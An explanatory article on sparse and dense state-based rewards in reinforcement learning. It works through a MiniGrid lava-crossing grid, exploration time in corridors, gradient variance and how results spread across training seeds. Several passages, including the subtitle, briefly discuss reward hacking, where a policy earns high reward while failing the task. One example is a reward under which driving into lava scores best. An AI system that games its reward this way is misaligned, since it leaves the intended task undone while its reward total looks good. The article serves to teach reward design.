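# Sparse and dense state-based rewards in reinforcement learning: speed, variance, and policies that earn reward but fail the task

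## How a robot learns a route from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers have used it to play board games and video games and to control robots. It is also a popular approach to path planning, where a robot has to find its way to a destination through unfamiliar surroundings. The robot learns the route itself, but a person has to write the reward, usually as a formula based on the robot's situation. The formula might add a set amount for arriving and subtract a set amount for every second on the way.

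A sparse reward separates good behaviour from bad only at rare events, usually when the robot reaches the goal. A dense reward changes from step to step, so it can guide the robot before it has ever reached the goal. The choice between them affects how fast the robot learns, how much results vary between training runs, and whether the trained robot does the job at all.

### A grid with a line of lava

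MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds on which researchers test learning algorithms. In one task, a robot starts in a corner of a room and a green square is in the opposite corner. Between them is a line of lava with a single gap. *Crossing*, the Farama Foundation's official description of the task, gives the instruction as "avoid the lava and get to the green goal square".

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses a version small enough to work through by hand. The grid has 9×9 cells, and the outermost ring is wall. Cells are written as (column, row), so the robot starts in column 1, row 1, at (1,1), and the goal is at (7,7). An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the goal, enters lava, or has taken 324 steps. In the paper's experiments, the map changes every episode and the robot sees only a small patch around itself.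 The example here keeps the arithmetic simple by using one fixed map and a robot that knows its position. Lava fills column 4 except for a gap at row 5.

The robot can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell, and it starts facing right. Its shortest safe route is two cells forward, a turn, four cells down, a turn, four cells across through the gap, a turn, and two cells down to the goal. The route takes fifteen actions, made up of twelve moves and three turns.

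### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical description of a problem like this is the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- A set of states. A state is a complete description of the situation, here the robot's cell and the direction it faces. There are 43 cells without lava and four directions, which gives 172 states.
- A set of actions, here the two turns and the forward move.
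- Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. On the grid every chance is 0 or 1. For a real robot whose wheels slip, "forward" might move it 90% of the time and leave it in place otherwise.
- A reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which gives a number for each step.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

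"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened before. The reward has the same limitation. A state-based reward is one that a formula computes from the current state, or from a single step between two states, with no memory of earlier history. (Some tasks do need memory: Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, give the example of visiting several places in a set order.)

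A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state. It can be deterministic or it can assign probabilities to the actions. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later ones shrunk by powers of $\gamma$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A robot that reaches the goal on its fifteenth action has a return of $0.99^{14} \approx 0.87$. One that arrives on its hundredth gets $0.99^{99} \approx 0.37$, and one that never arrives gets 0. Discounting therefore favours short routes, even though the reward itself does not depend on time. It also keeps the return finite when an episode could go on forever.

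Most learning methods use estimates of future return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. At the start of the grid, moving forward has a Q-value of 0.87 if the robot acts optimally afterwards. Turning right, to face down the first column, has the same value because it also begins a fifteen-action route. Turning left wastes two actions, because the robot has to turn back, so its Q-value is $0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$. With the correct Q-values for all 172 states, the robot could follow a best policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

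### How the policy improves

The agent starts without those numbers. In Q-learning it keeps a table of guesses, one for each pair of state and action (516 entries here), and corrects one entry after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old guess and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the entry moves. If every entry is 0, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the robot steps from (7,6) into the goal, the entry for "forward" in (7,6) rises to 0.5, and then to 0.75 the next time the robot makes that step. While it learns, the robot mostly takes the action with the highest current entry, but occasionally takes a random one to find out about actions it has not tried. When the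 states are camera images rather than grid cells, a neural network replaces the table.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is typically a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that outputs a probability for each action. The agent runs some episodes and then changes the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

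The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely, and the return $G_t$ scales the step in that direction. Actions followed by high returns become more likely relative to actions followed by low ones. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, that this estimate can vary a great deal from one batch of episodes to the next, so many methods also learn a value function and subtract it from the return to make the updates vary less. PPO, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar used for training, is one of these methods, and it also limits how much one update can change the policy.

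Both families of methods use the reward as a number and nothing else. Neither has access to the instruction about the lava.

### Four rewards for one task

An engineer might write any of these four formulas for the grid. Let $d(s)$ be the straight-line distance in cells from the robot to the goal. At the start it is $\sqrt{72} \approx 8.49$.

- The goal reward is +1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise.
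- The minimum-time reward is −1 for every step until the robot reaches the goal, which ends the episode.
- The distance reward is $-d(s')$, minus the distance that remains after the step.
- The step-closer reward is the goal reward plus a bonus of $\max(0,\ d(s) - d(s'))/8.49$. A step that brings the robot nearer earns the bonus, and a step away costs nothing.

The division by 8.49 comes from Khabibullaev and Dandekar, who trained agents with this bonus. It makes the bonuses add up to 1 for a robot that only ever moves closer to the goal.

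| Step | Goal reward | Minimum-time reward | Distance reward | Step-closer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from (1,1) to (2,1) | 0 | −1 | −7.81 | +0.08 |
| Turn on the spot at (2,1) | 0 | −1 | −7.81 | 0 |
| Back from (2,1) to (1,1) | 0 | −1 | −8.49 | 0 |
| Last step, (7,6) to (7,7) | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.12 |

The values in the distance and step-closer columns differ between the first and third rows, so a robot that has never reached the goal can learn from them that going forward is better than going back. These rewards are dense. The goal reward, which is 0 in the top three rows, is the standard example of a sparse reward.

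The minimum-time reward is sparse even though the robot receives it at every step, because it is always −1. After ten steps without arrival, every robot has collected −10, whether it is standing in front of the gap or has been spinning in the corner. The totals differ only when one attempt ends sooner than another. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore call it "an extreme form of sparse reward" in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*.

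A short calculation makes the point exact. If the robot arrives with its $T$-th action and only the goal ends an episode, the goal reward gives a return of $\gamma^{T-1}$, and the minimum-time reward gives

$$-(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ this equals −100 plus 99 times the return under the goal reward. For the fifteen-action route that is −100 + 86 = −14. A robot that never arrives gets −100 under one reward and 0 under the other. So the two returns differ only in scale and starting point, and they rank all policies in the same order. The stream of −1s contains no information about the route that the single +1 lacks. (Without discounting the two do come apart: the minimum-time return is then simply $-T$, while the goal reward gives 1 for any arrival, however late.)

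Only the goal should end an episode on this grid. If lava ended it too, a robot could drive straight ahead into column 4 with its third action and finish with a return of −3, compared with −15 for the shortest safe route (both without discounting). Driving into the lava quickly would then earn the highest return. Under the minimum-time reward, a fall therefore has to send the robot back to the start while the step count continues. Vasan and colleagues treat an expired time limit the same way and add a penalty for the time a reset takes. In their example, with a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20, a robot that times out three times and then needs 25 steps has a return of −385.

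MiniGrid's default reward falls between the goal reward and the minimum-time reward. It gives $1 - 0.9\,n/324$ for arriving after $n$ steps and 0 for any failure, so the fifteen-action route earns about 0.96 and a route of 300 actions earns about 0.17. *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees* (2026) describes this default as sparse and spreads the deduction over the episode as a small constant penalty per step. The total stays the same for a robot that arrives, but a robot that times out now ends at −0.9 instead of 0. The constant penalty gives the robot no more guidance along the way than −1 per step does.

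Definitions of sparse and dense rewards vary. Murphy defines a sparse reward as one that is zero for almost all states and actions, which would exclude the minimum-time reward. But learning depends on whether the reward differs between better and worse steps, and by that measure the minimum-time reward belongs with the goal reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses a stricter test for dense rewards. Roughly, a reward is dense if an agent that greedily follows it does as well as one with extra guidance about what lies ahead. The distance reward would presumably fail that test on the lava grid, because a robot that always took the step with the highest reward would move forward twice from the start and then into the lava. In the usual, looser sense, a dense reward gives guidance at every step, but that guidance can be wrong.

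### The task, the reward and the trained policy

The intended task is what the designer wants the robot to do, which here is to reach the far corner without touching lava. The reward is the formula that stands in for that task during training. The policy is what training produces. Any two of these can fail to match, though phrases like "we trained the robot to cross the lava" treat all three as one thing.

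MiniGrid's default reward does not fully match the task. The instruction mentions the lava, but a robot that falls in gets the same reward of 0 as one that runs out of time, even though these failures are very different for a real machine.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that agents trained on that default reward did not always learn the behaviour it favoured. They examined five training runs with different seeds, the random numbers that start a run. When the trained policies always took their most probable action, they never entered the lava, but they ran out of time in 38% of test episodes, each time with the robot going round in a loop. Crossing the gap earned far more reward than looping, but training had not yet produced policies that always crossed. In the opposite problem, called reward hacking, a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that fails the task.

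Researchers cannot detect such a failure from the reward total, so they must measure success at the task separately. Khabibullaev and Dandekar count arrivals and deaths in lava. Vasan and colleagues train a robot arm to move its fingertip to a target. Whichever reward they trained it on, they measure how many steps the arm takes to reach the target and how long it stays there.

Balakrishnan and colleagues write that in robotic path planning, sparse rewards, given only when the task is completed, lead to poor convergence and high variance in training. They also write that badly designed state-based rewards can produce policies that earn the maximum reward and still fail the task or behave unsafely. For any reward an engineer might write for the grid, we can therefore ask how much its sparsity slows learning and makes it less reliable, and what unwanted behaviour its density might lead the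 robot to learn.

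## Why a rarely given reward slows learning

When only reaching the goal gives a reward, learning is slow for two reasons. The robot first has to reach the goal at least once by chance. Then the goal's value has to spread back through the robot's estimates to its starting point. The two delays have different remedies, so it helps to work out how long each step takes.

### Finding the goal by chance

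Suppose the robot must make $n$ correct moves in a row to reach the far end of a corridor, where the only reward is. In every cell, one of its two actions moves it forward a cell and the other sends it back to the start. (In the first cell, the wrong action leaves it where it is.) Until the robot gets to the end, it has received no reward that favors either action, so it picks each half the time.

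Let $E_n$ be the average number of moves it needs. The robot first has to make $n-1$ correct moves in a row, which takes $E_{n-1}$ moves on average, and then it makes one more. Half the time this last move is correct and the robot has arrived. The other half, it is back at the start and needs another $E_n$ moves. So

$$E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_n, \quad\text{which gives}\quad E_n = 2E_{n-1} + 2.$$

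Since $E_0 = 0$, the averages are 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, following the formula $2^{n+1} - 2$. Ten correct moves in a row take 2,046 steps on average, and twenty take about 2.1 million. If each attempt ended after 324 steps, as on the lava grid, only about one attempt in 7,000 would reach the end of the twenty-move corridor.

Koenig's doctoral thesis on robot navigation, *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997), analyses a nearly identical corridor and shows that the problem can arise even if wrong moves don't send the robot back to the start. In a "quicksand" corridor, a wrong move sends the robot back only one cell, but two of the three actions in each cell are wrong, except in the first cell, where every action leads forward. The average still grows exponentially. It stays small if the robot is equally likely to move one cell forward or one cell back.

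| Correct moves from start to goal | Wrong move returns to start, 1 of 2 actions wrong | Wrong move costs one cell, 2 of 3 actions wrong | Wrong move costs one cell, 1 of 2 actions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 109 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 4,062 | 110 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 4,194,240 | 420 |

Ordinary grid worlds are closer to the last column, because a robot can undo most of its moves. Koenig warns that this makes them poor tests, because even inefficient methods do well on them. He also concedes that no real-world task known at the time resembled the other two corridors. The lava grid is a mixture. A wrong turn wastes a couple of actions, but if falling into lava sends the robot back to the start, the stretch beside the lava works like the first corridor.

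### Passing the value back

Suppose the robot has just reached the end of the ten-move corridor for the first time. It uses Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.99$, a learning rate of 1 and a table full of zeros. It always takes the action with the highest entry and breaks ties at random.

After all those moves, the only entry that has changed is "forward" in the tenth cell, which is now 1. Every earlier move led to a cell whose entries were still 0, so its update changed nothing. On the next successful attempt, the robot wanders as before until it steps from the ninth cell into the tenth. The entry for that step becomes $0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$. The success after that sets "forward" in the eighth cell to about 0.98. The value moves back one cell per successful attempt, so it reaches the first cell on the tenth success.

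Each success is easier than the last, because the robot has a shorter stretch to cross by luck. The second needs nine lucky moves in a row, which take 1,022 moves on average, and the third needs eight, which take 510. All ten successes together take 4,117 moves on average. The first takes about half of these, so in this corridor passing the value back takes about as many moves as finding the goal.

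Multi-step returns shorten the second half of the work. One-step Q-learning looks one reward ahead and then relies on the table. An $m$-step version adds up $m$ actual rewards before it consults the table:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{m-1} r_{t+m-1} + \gamma^m \max_a Q(s_{t+m}, a)$$

With $m = 5$, the first success gives a value to the last five cells and the second success to the other five. The average total falls from 4,117 moves to 2,113. With $m = 10$, the first success gives a value to all ten, and the total is 2,046. No choice of $m$ can lower it further, because the robot still has to find the goal.

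Long returns have the drawback of also giving credit to useless moves. Suppose the robot makes a wrong move in the first cell and then ten correct ones. If $m$ covers the whole attempt, the wrong move gets an entry of $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, only slightly less than the 0.91 for the correct move in the same cell. The basic policy-gradient update, which weights every action by the return that followed it, has the same strength and drawback.

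### Charging for every action

In the early 1990s, theorists had concluded that Q-learning could need exponentially many steps to reach a goal without extra mechanisms. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) proved that a much smaller change was enough, namely a reward of −1 for every action. When Q-learning starts with a table of zeros and receives a reward only at the goal, it moves at random until its first success, which takes exponentially long in the corridors above. With the −1 reward, the same algorithm needs at most a fixed multiple of $n^3$ steps, written $O(n^3)$, where $n$ is now the number of states.

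In the first cell of the corridor, the robot tries the wrong action, and that action's entry falls to −1. "Forward" is still at 0, so the robot takes it next. If it then makes a wrong move in the second cell, the entry for that move falls to −2, which is −1 for the move plus −1 for the best entry in the first cell, where the robot has landed. Untried actions look better than tried ones, and entries keep falling wherever the robot goes in circles, so it eventually moves somewhere new.

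With no discounting, an entry in the table never drops below minus the fewest steps in which the robot can reach the goal starting with that action. In the twenty-move corridor, the lowest possible values are −20, −19 and so on up to −1 for the correct actions, and −21 for each of the twenty wrong ones, which add up to −630. Each move lowers the sum of the table by one on average, apart from a correction of at most 20 for wrong moves in the first cell. The robot must therefore reach the goal within 650 moves, compared with an average of 2.1 million for the random walk.

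The minimum-time reward contains no more information about the route than the goal reward does. Learning speed differs because every entry in the table starts at 0. When every action gives a reward of −1, 0 is too high a value for any action, so trying an action lowers its value and the robot moves on to others. When only reaching the goal gives a reward, 0 is the lowest possible value, so an action that has been tried without success looks no worse than an untried one. Koenig shows that the goal reward gives the same $O(n^3)$ bound if every entry starts at 1.

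No method that starts without knowledge of the task can do better than $n^3$ in the worst case. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, prove this with a line of $n$ states. From each state, one action leads to the next state and the others jump back to each of the earlier ones. The robot cannot tell them apart until it has tried them, and with the worst luck it tries every backward jump first. In state $i$ there are $i-1$ of these. A jump back to state $j$ costs one move, and the return costs another $i-j$. Adding up all the jumps, returns and forward moves gives

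$$\frac{n^3 - n}{6}$$

steps. For 21 states that is 1,540. A robot that moved at random would need more than $20!$ steps on average, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$.

A map can still help in easier cases. Koenig and Simmons describe a variant of Q-learning that records where each action led and takes the shortest known path to the next untried action. It never needs more steps than plain Q-learning. In one task with 101 states, it needs at most 3,974 steps, while plain Q-learning can need 62,475.

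The proofs cover deterministic tasks with a learning rate of 1 and a separate table entry for every action. When outcomes are random, a few unlucky results can push the entry for a good action below its true value. A robot that always takes the action with the highest entry may then never try that action again. Replacing the table with a neural network also weakens the argument, because updating one state shifts the estimates for similar ones. Actions may then lose their high starting values before the robot tries them.

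### How guidance cuts the search

Penalizing actions makes the robot search systematically, but it may still have to try everything. Designers can spare it much of that work by adding extra reward that hints at where the goal is, which is called shaping. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) study how much exploration a good hint can save. Their first illustration is a maze in which the robot starts in the middle and the goal is on one side. The robot explores nearly the whole maze without a hint, but with one it can ignore the half away from the goal.

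UCBVI is an exploration algorithm that adds a bonus to its value estimates for actions the robot has rarely tried. A modified version also uses a rough guess $\tilde V(s)$ of the best achievable return $V^*(s)$ from each state. The guess may be wrong, but there must be a factor $\beta \geq 1$ for which $V^*(s) \leq \beta \tilde V(s)$ in every state, so that $\beta \tilde V(s)$ is an upper bound on the return. The modified algorithm lowers any estimate above this bound and also uses the guess to set the size of the bonus.

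Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.8, while the ceiling for everything down the left branch is 0.5. At first the bonus can make the left branch look attractive, but it shrinks with each visit. Once the estimate for "left" drops below 0.8, the robot stops going there, so it no longer visits any of the states behind that branch, however many there are. The number of visits needed to rule out the branch grows at most with the square of the largest ceiling divided by the gap between the two values, which here is 0.3.

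Gupta and colleagues measure the benefit in terms of regret, the total return the robot loses during learning compared with the best policy. The main term of their bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of states the hint doesn't rule out. Halving the number of those states therefore cuts that term by about 30%. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

Their simulations fit this account. In a double corridor, where the robot starts in the middle and half the cells lead away from the goal, the hint greatly sped up learning. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration goes the same way. Guesses with a $\beta$ of 1.2 or 1.5 worked about equally well, but very loose guesses slowed learning, especially in the corridors.

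These guesses came from multiplying the true best values by random factors, which an engineer could not do for an unsolved task. The straight-line distance on the lava grid is a more realistic hint. A robot at distance $d$ needs at least $d$ actions, so its discounted return cannot exceed $0.99^{d-1}$. This bound is valid but loose. For turning left at the start, away from the goal, the bound is $0.99^{8.49} \approx 0.92$. The best route has a return of only 0.87, so the hint does not rule out even that useless turn. The distance ignores the lava, and a hint has to reflect the real obstacles to remove much of the search.

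### The effective horizon

Worst-case results are poor predictors of which tasks are hard in practice. With $A$ actions and $T$ steps per attempt, there are $A^T$ possible action sequences, and in the worst case an agent must try about half of them. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, that would take about $10^{25}$ steps. Yet PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, solve it in under 1.5 million steps.

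Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, explain the difference with a deliberately simple algorithm called GORP. At the first step, it tries every sequence of $k$ actions. It completes each one $m$ times with random actions to the end of the episode and averages the returns. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the procedure from the next step. The total cost is

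$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ with which GORP finds the best policy at least half the time. Roughly, it is the number of steps a learner must search exhaustively before random play becomes informative enough.

Suppose a task has ten steps with two actions at each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. After a correct first action, random play succeeds once in 512 tries on average, and after a wrong one it never succeeds. GORP needs hundreds of completions to detect the difference, and the effective horizon is about as long as the task. Suppose instead that every correct action earns 1 until the first mistake. A correct first action then leads to a total reward of about 2 on average and a wrong one leads to 0, so a single completion is enough. If this second task gave all its reward at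 the end, the totals would be the same, and so would the effective horizon. By this measure, delaying a reward does no harm as long as partly correct behaviour earns part of it.

To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues mapped out every state of 155 tasks from Atari, MiniGrid and Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games. In 104 of them, an agent could act perfectly by always choosing the action that gave the best results when followed by random play. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51. Among the tasks PPO solved, the effective horizon predicted training times with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.69 for the best earlier theory and 0.77 when DQN's training times were used to predict PPO's.

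The evidence on shaping is weaker. The team trained agents on 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks and compared predicted with actual changes in training time. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, where an older measure reached 0.70. Theories that leave out the reward, and so predict no change, were typically off by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. Shaping therefore typically made a fairly modest difference in these small tasks, although its effect can be larger in a long corridor.

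GORP works only where the same actions always lead to the same result. To handle random outcomes, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced GORP's averages with predictions from a neural network. They tested the new algorithm, SQIRL, on the same 155 tasks, with a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, DQN 76 and PPO 96. SQIRL never solved a task that both DQN and PPO failed, which suggests that all three depend on random play being informative.

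An engineer cannot easily use the effective horizon to choose a reward, because computing it requires a complete table of the task. The effective horizon also assumes a fixed list of actions, so it does not directly apply to a robot with continuous steering.

### Rare rewards and late rewards

A reward can be rare because few behaviours earn it, or because it arrives only at the end. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the two in an exactly solvable model. An agent learns by policy gradient to choose a series of velocities. It gets a high reward only if it finishes close to a target, and a small penalty for effort.

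When the agent's average endpoint starts close to the target, learning is fast. Farther away, the learning time grows exponentially with the square of the distance. If we measure distance in target widths (widened by the agent's own random exploration), moving the initial average endpoint from three widths away to five multiplies the learning time by several hundred. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but it does not grow with the number of time steps. A longer sequence only adds a final phase of learning, in which an agent that already reaches the target learns to take a straighter path.

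This agrees with the effective horizon in that the narrow target slows learning and the delay has little effect. But the model's assumptions make late rewards easier to learn from. The agent picks all its velocities in advance, with separate parameters for each step, and only their sum affects whether it hits the target. The equations also describe average updates over a very large number of episodes, which removes the random variation of a real training run.

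Delay did matter in an experiment with neural networks. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) used a grid where several agents have to reach an exit and must block laser beams for one another on the way. The original reward function gives no reward for crossing a laser. They added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, then delayed it by zero to four steps. Over 30 seeds per setting, shorter delays led to better policies, even though the number of rewards was the same. The likely reason is that their learning method, like Q-learning, bases each value estimate on the estimate for the next state, so every step of delay adds a step through which value must spread backward. GORP and the model of Vastola and Rajan avoid this problem by using the return of the whole episode.

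Molinghen and Lenaerts also show that counting rewards is a poor way to judge difficulty. One of their small grids has 101 possible transitions, three of which are rewarded. Disabling up to four of the unrewarded transitions raises the rewarded share, yet random exploration then reaches the exit less often. They argue that the difficulty often comes from a passage that every successful route must cross but that earns no reward. Two algorithms designed to discover subgoals failed on a map with such passages, but completed it once crossing them earned a reward. The gap in the lava is one of these passages, because every safe route goes through it and, under the goal reward, the agent earns nothing for reaching it.

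## Why a rarely given reward makes learning noisy

The learning times in the corridor were averages, and a single robot can learn much faster or slower than average. Chance affects training in two ways, and a rare reward tends to make both worse. Update noise arises because each change to the policy is based on a limited sample of episodes, so it points only roughly in the right direction. Run-to-run spread arises because chance builds up over a whole run, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds can produce very different policies.

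### Noise in a single update

Suppose a robot picks one of 100 routes at random and only one leads to the goal, so its chance of success $p$ is 0.01. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The basic policy-gradient update multiplies the return by a gradient term, $s$.

A failed episode has a return of 0 and contributes nothing. The average estimate from one episode is therefore $p\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{success}]$, and its average squared length is $p\,\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2 \mid \text{success}]$. The variance is the second quantity minus the squared length of the first. Dividing by the squared length of the true gradient gives

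$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{gradient}^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2 \mid \text{success}]}{p\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{success}]\big\|^2} - 1 \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p} - 1.$$

The inequality holds because the average squared length of a set of vectors is at least the squared length of their average. With only one correct route, every success has the same $s$, so the two sides are equal. At $p = 0.01$ the ratio is 99. Averaging over $N$ episodes divides the ratio by $N$, so the robot needs 99 episodes before noise and signal are equal, and 9,900 before the typical error is a tenth of the signal.

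*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves an equivalent bound for language models, which implies that a learner needs on the order of $1/p$ attempts to tell reliably whether to raise or lower a parameter. The proof assumes only that failed attempts earn no reward, so it also applies to robots.

The noise is worst in long tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) shows that when $n$ parts must all succeed, each with probability $q$, the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to $q^{n/2}$. If the first wrong move ended an attempt in the ten-move corridor, $p$ would be 1/1,024 and the variance would be at least 1,023 times the squared gradient. For twenty moves, the factor would be over a million.

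### Batches without a success

A batch of $N$ episodes collected for one update contains no success with probability $(1-p)^N$. For 64 episodes, that is 53% at $p = 0.01$ and 94% at $p = 0.001$. Without a success, every return in the batch is 0, so the basic update is 0 and the robot learns nothing.

The other batches give estimates that are too large. At $p = 0.01$, one success in 64 episodes gives an estimate 1.6 times the true average, and two successes give 3.1 times. The policy therefore doesn't change after about half of the batches and changes too much after the rest. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about 300 episodes at $p = 0.01$ and 3,000 at $p = 0.001$.

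Empty batches are a practical problem in language-model training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model being trained to fix software bugs, where nearly every group of attempts scored all zeros. Changes that stabilised the run gave the model no new bug-fixing ability. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compares four methods on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Two of them estimate the value of intermediate steps, which should give finer guidance, but they compute those estimates from the same final reward. All four methods ended with no successes, though they all worked on an easier version of the task that the model sometimes solved from the start.

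A robot that explores more widely may succeed more often, but the wider exploration can also add noise. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies*, drew actions from a distribution that occasionally produces very large ones. This change alone made gradient estimates vary so much that training became unstable, so the team had to average each gradient with earlier ones.

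### What subtracting the average can do

The usual way to reduce update noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each return. This leaves the expected update unchanged because the vectors $s$ average to zero over the policy's choices. With 100 routes, a success now counts as 0.99 and a failure as −0.01, but the ratio of variance to squared gradient falls only from 99 to 98. With two routes, it falls from 1 to 0. The baseline helps less with 100 routes because a failure rules out only one of them, whereas with two routes a failure identifies the correct one.

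Subtracting the batch's own average reward doesn't help when no attempt in the batch earns the reward, since the average is then 0. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) gives the variance of a 0-or-1 reward after this subtraction as $p(1-p)(1-1/G)$, where $p$ is the probability that an attempt earns the reward and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. When $p$ is small and $G$ is large, the variance is nearly $p$, about the same as without the subtraction.

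Baselines matter far more if the reward is 0 for success and −1 for failure. This reward ranks policies in the same order, but 99% of episodes contribute a large vector that is almost entirely noise. In the 100-route example, the ratio is 9,899 without a baseline and 98 with one. The minimum-time reward has the same problem, because unsuccessful episodes have large negative returns.

### How identical settings produce different robots

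Suppose $p$ is 0.001 and the robot has 2,000 episodes to learn in. About one run in seven will never reach the goal by chance. In the others, a success raises $p$, so the next one tends to come sooner, and an early lead grows. When training stops, the robot has learned the task in some runs and is still moving at random in others.

Recent results show this kind of split. In Mountain Car, a standard test task, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives −1 per step for up to 200 steps. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), runs either solved it with a return of about −130 or failed with −200. On one robot-arm task in the same paper, one run in three succeeded. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports that six of eight runs in one setting learned to solve hard equations, while the stalled runs solved mostly the easiest class.

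Runs can also differ by degree. On an 8×8 grid with a sparse reward, *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) found success rates from 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds. Success during training predicted test success poorly. One run scored 0.46 in training and 0.53 in the test, while another scored 0.39 in training and 0.67 in the test. On the lava grid, Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured a standard deviation between runs of 0.32 with the default reward and 0.09 with a shortest-path hint.

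Factors other than early luck also make learning noisy. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained simulated robots from camera images, with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. On a walking task, most of the spread came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. The team then started pairs of runs from the same initial network and first experience. Scores within pairs were barely correlated, so the shared start did not decide the outcome. One numerical cause of the variance was that the network's outputs grew so large that actions stuck at their limits, where the gradient almost vanishes. Fixes for this and related problems cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. However, the paired runs shared only their first random experience, so luck later in training, such as the timing of a first success, could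 still matter.

Noisy updates can also make results vary between runs. In *SPIRE* (2024), robot arms first imitated demonstrations and then learned from sparse rewards. On a tool-hanging task, one run ended with 88% success and another with 0%. The failed policy moved sharply away from the demonstrated behaviour early on, probably because of an unusually large policy-gradient loss.

Agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings do not have to find the goal by chance. For these agents, *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found average variances across seeds of only 0.001 to 0.006 in goal-reaching tasks, or standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. This fits the idea that exploration causes much of the spread between seeds, although the learning methods differ in other ways.

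### Reporting results across runs

If seven of ten runs have a success rate of 0.90 and three have 0, the mean is 0.63, a rate that none of the runs had. The median is 0.90, which doesn't reflect the failures at all. The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters, is 0.81 and leaves out most of the failures. Real results can be similar. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a computer-use agent to click a particular button, and five runs scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, with a mean of 0.53.

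A small number of runs can miss failures altogether. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a task on which about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. With ten runs, a researcher would see no such failures about 60% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require 59 runs, but published tables often report results from only three seeds.

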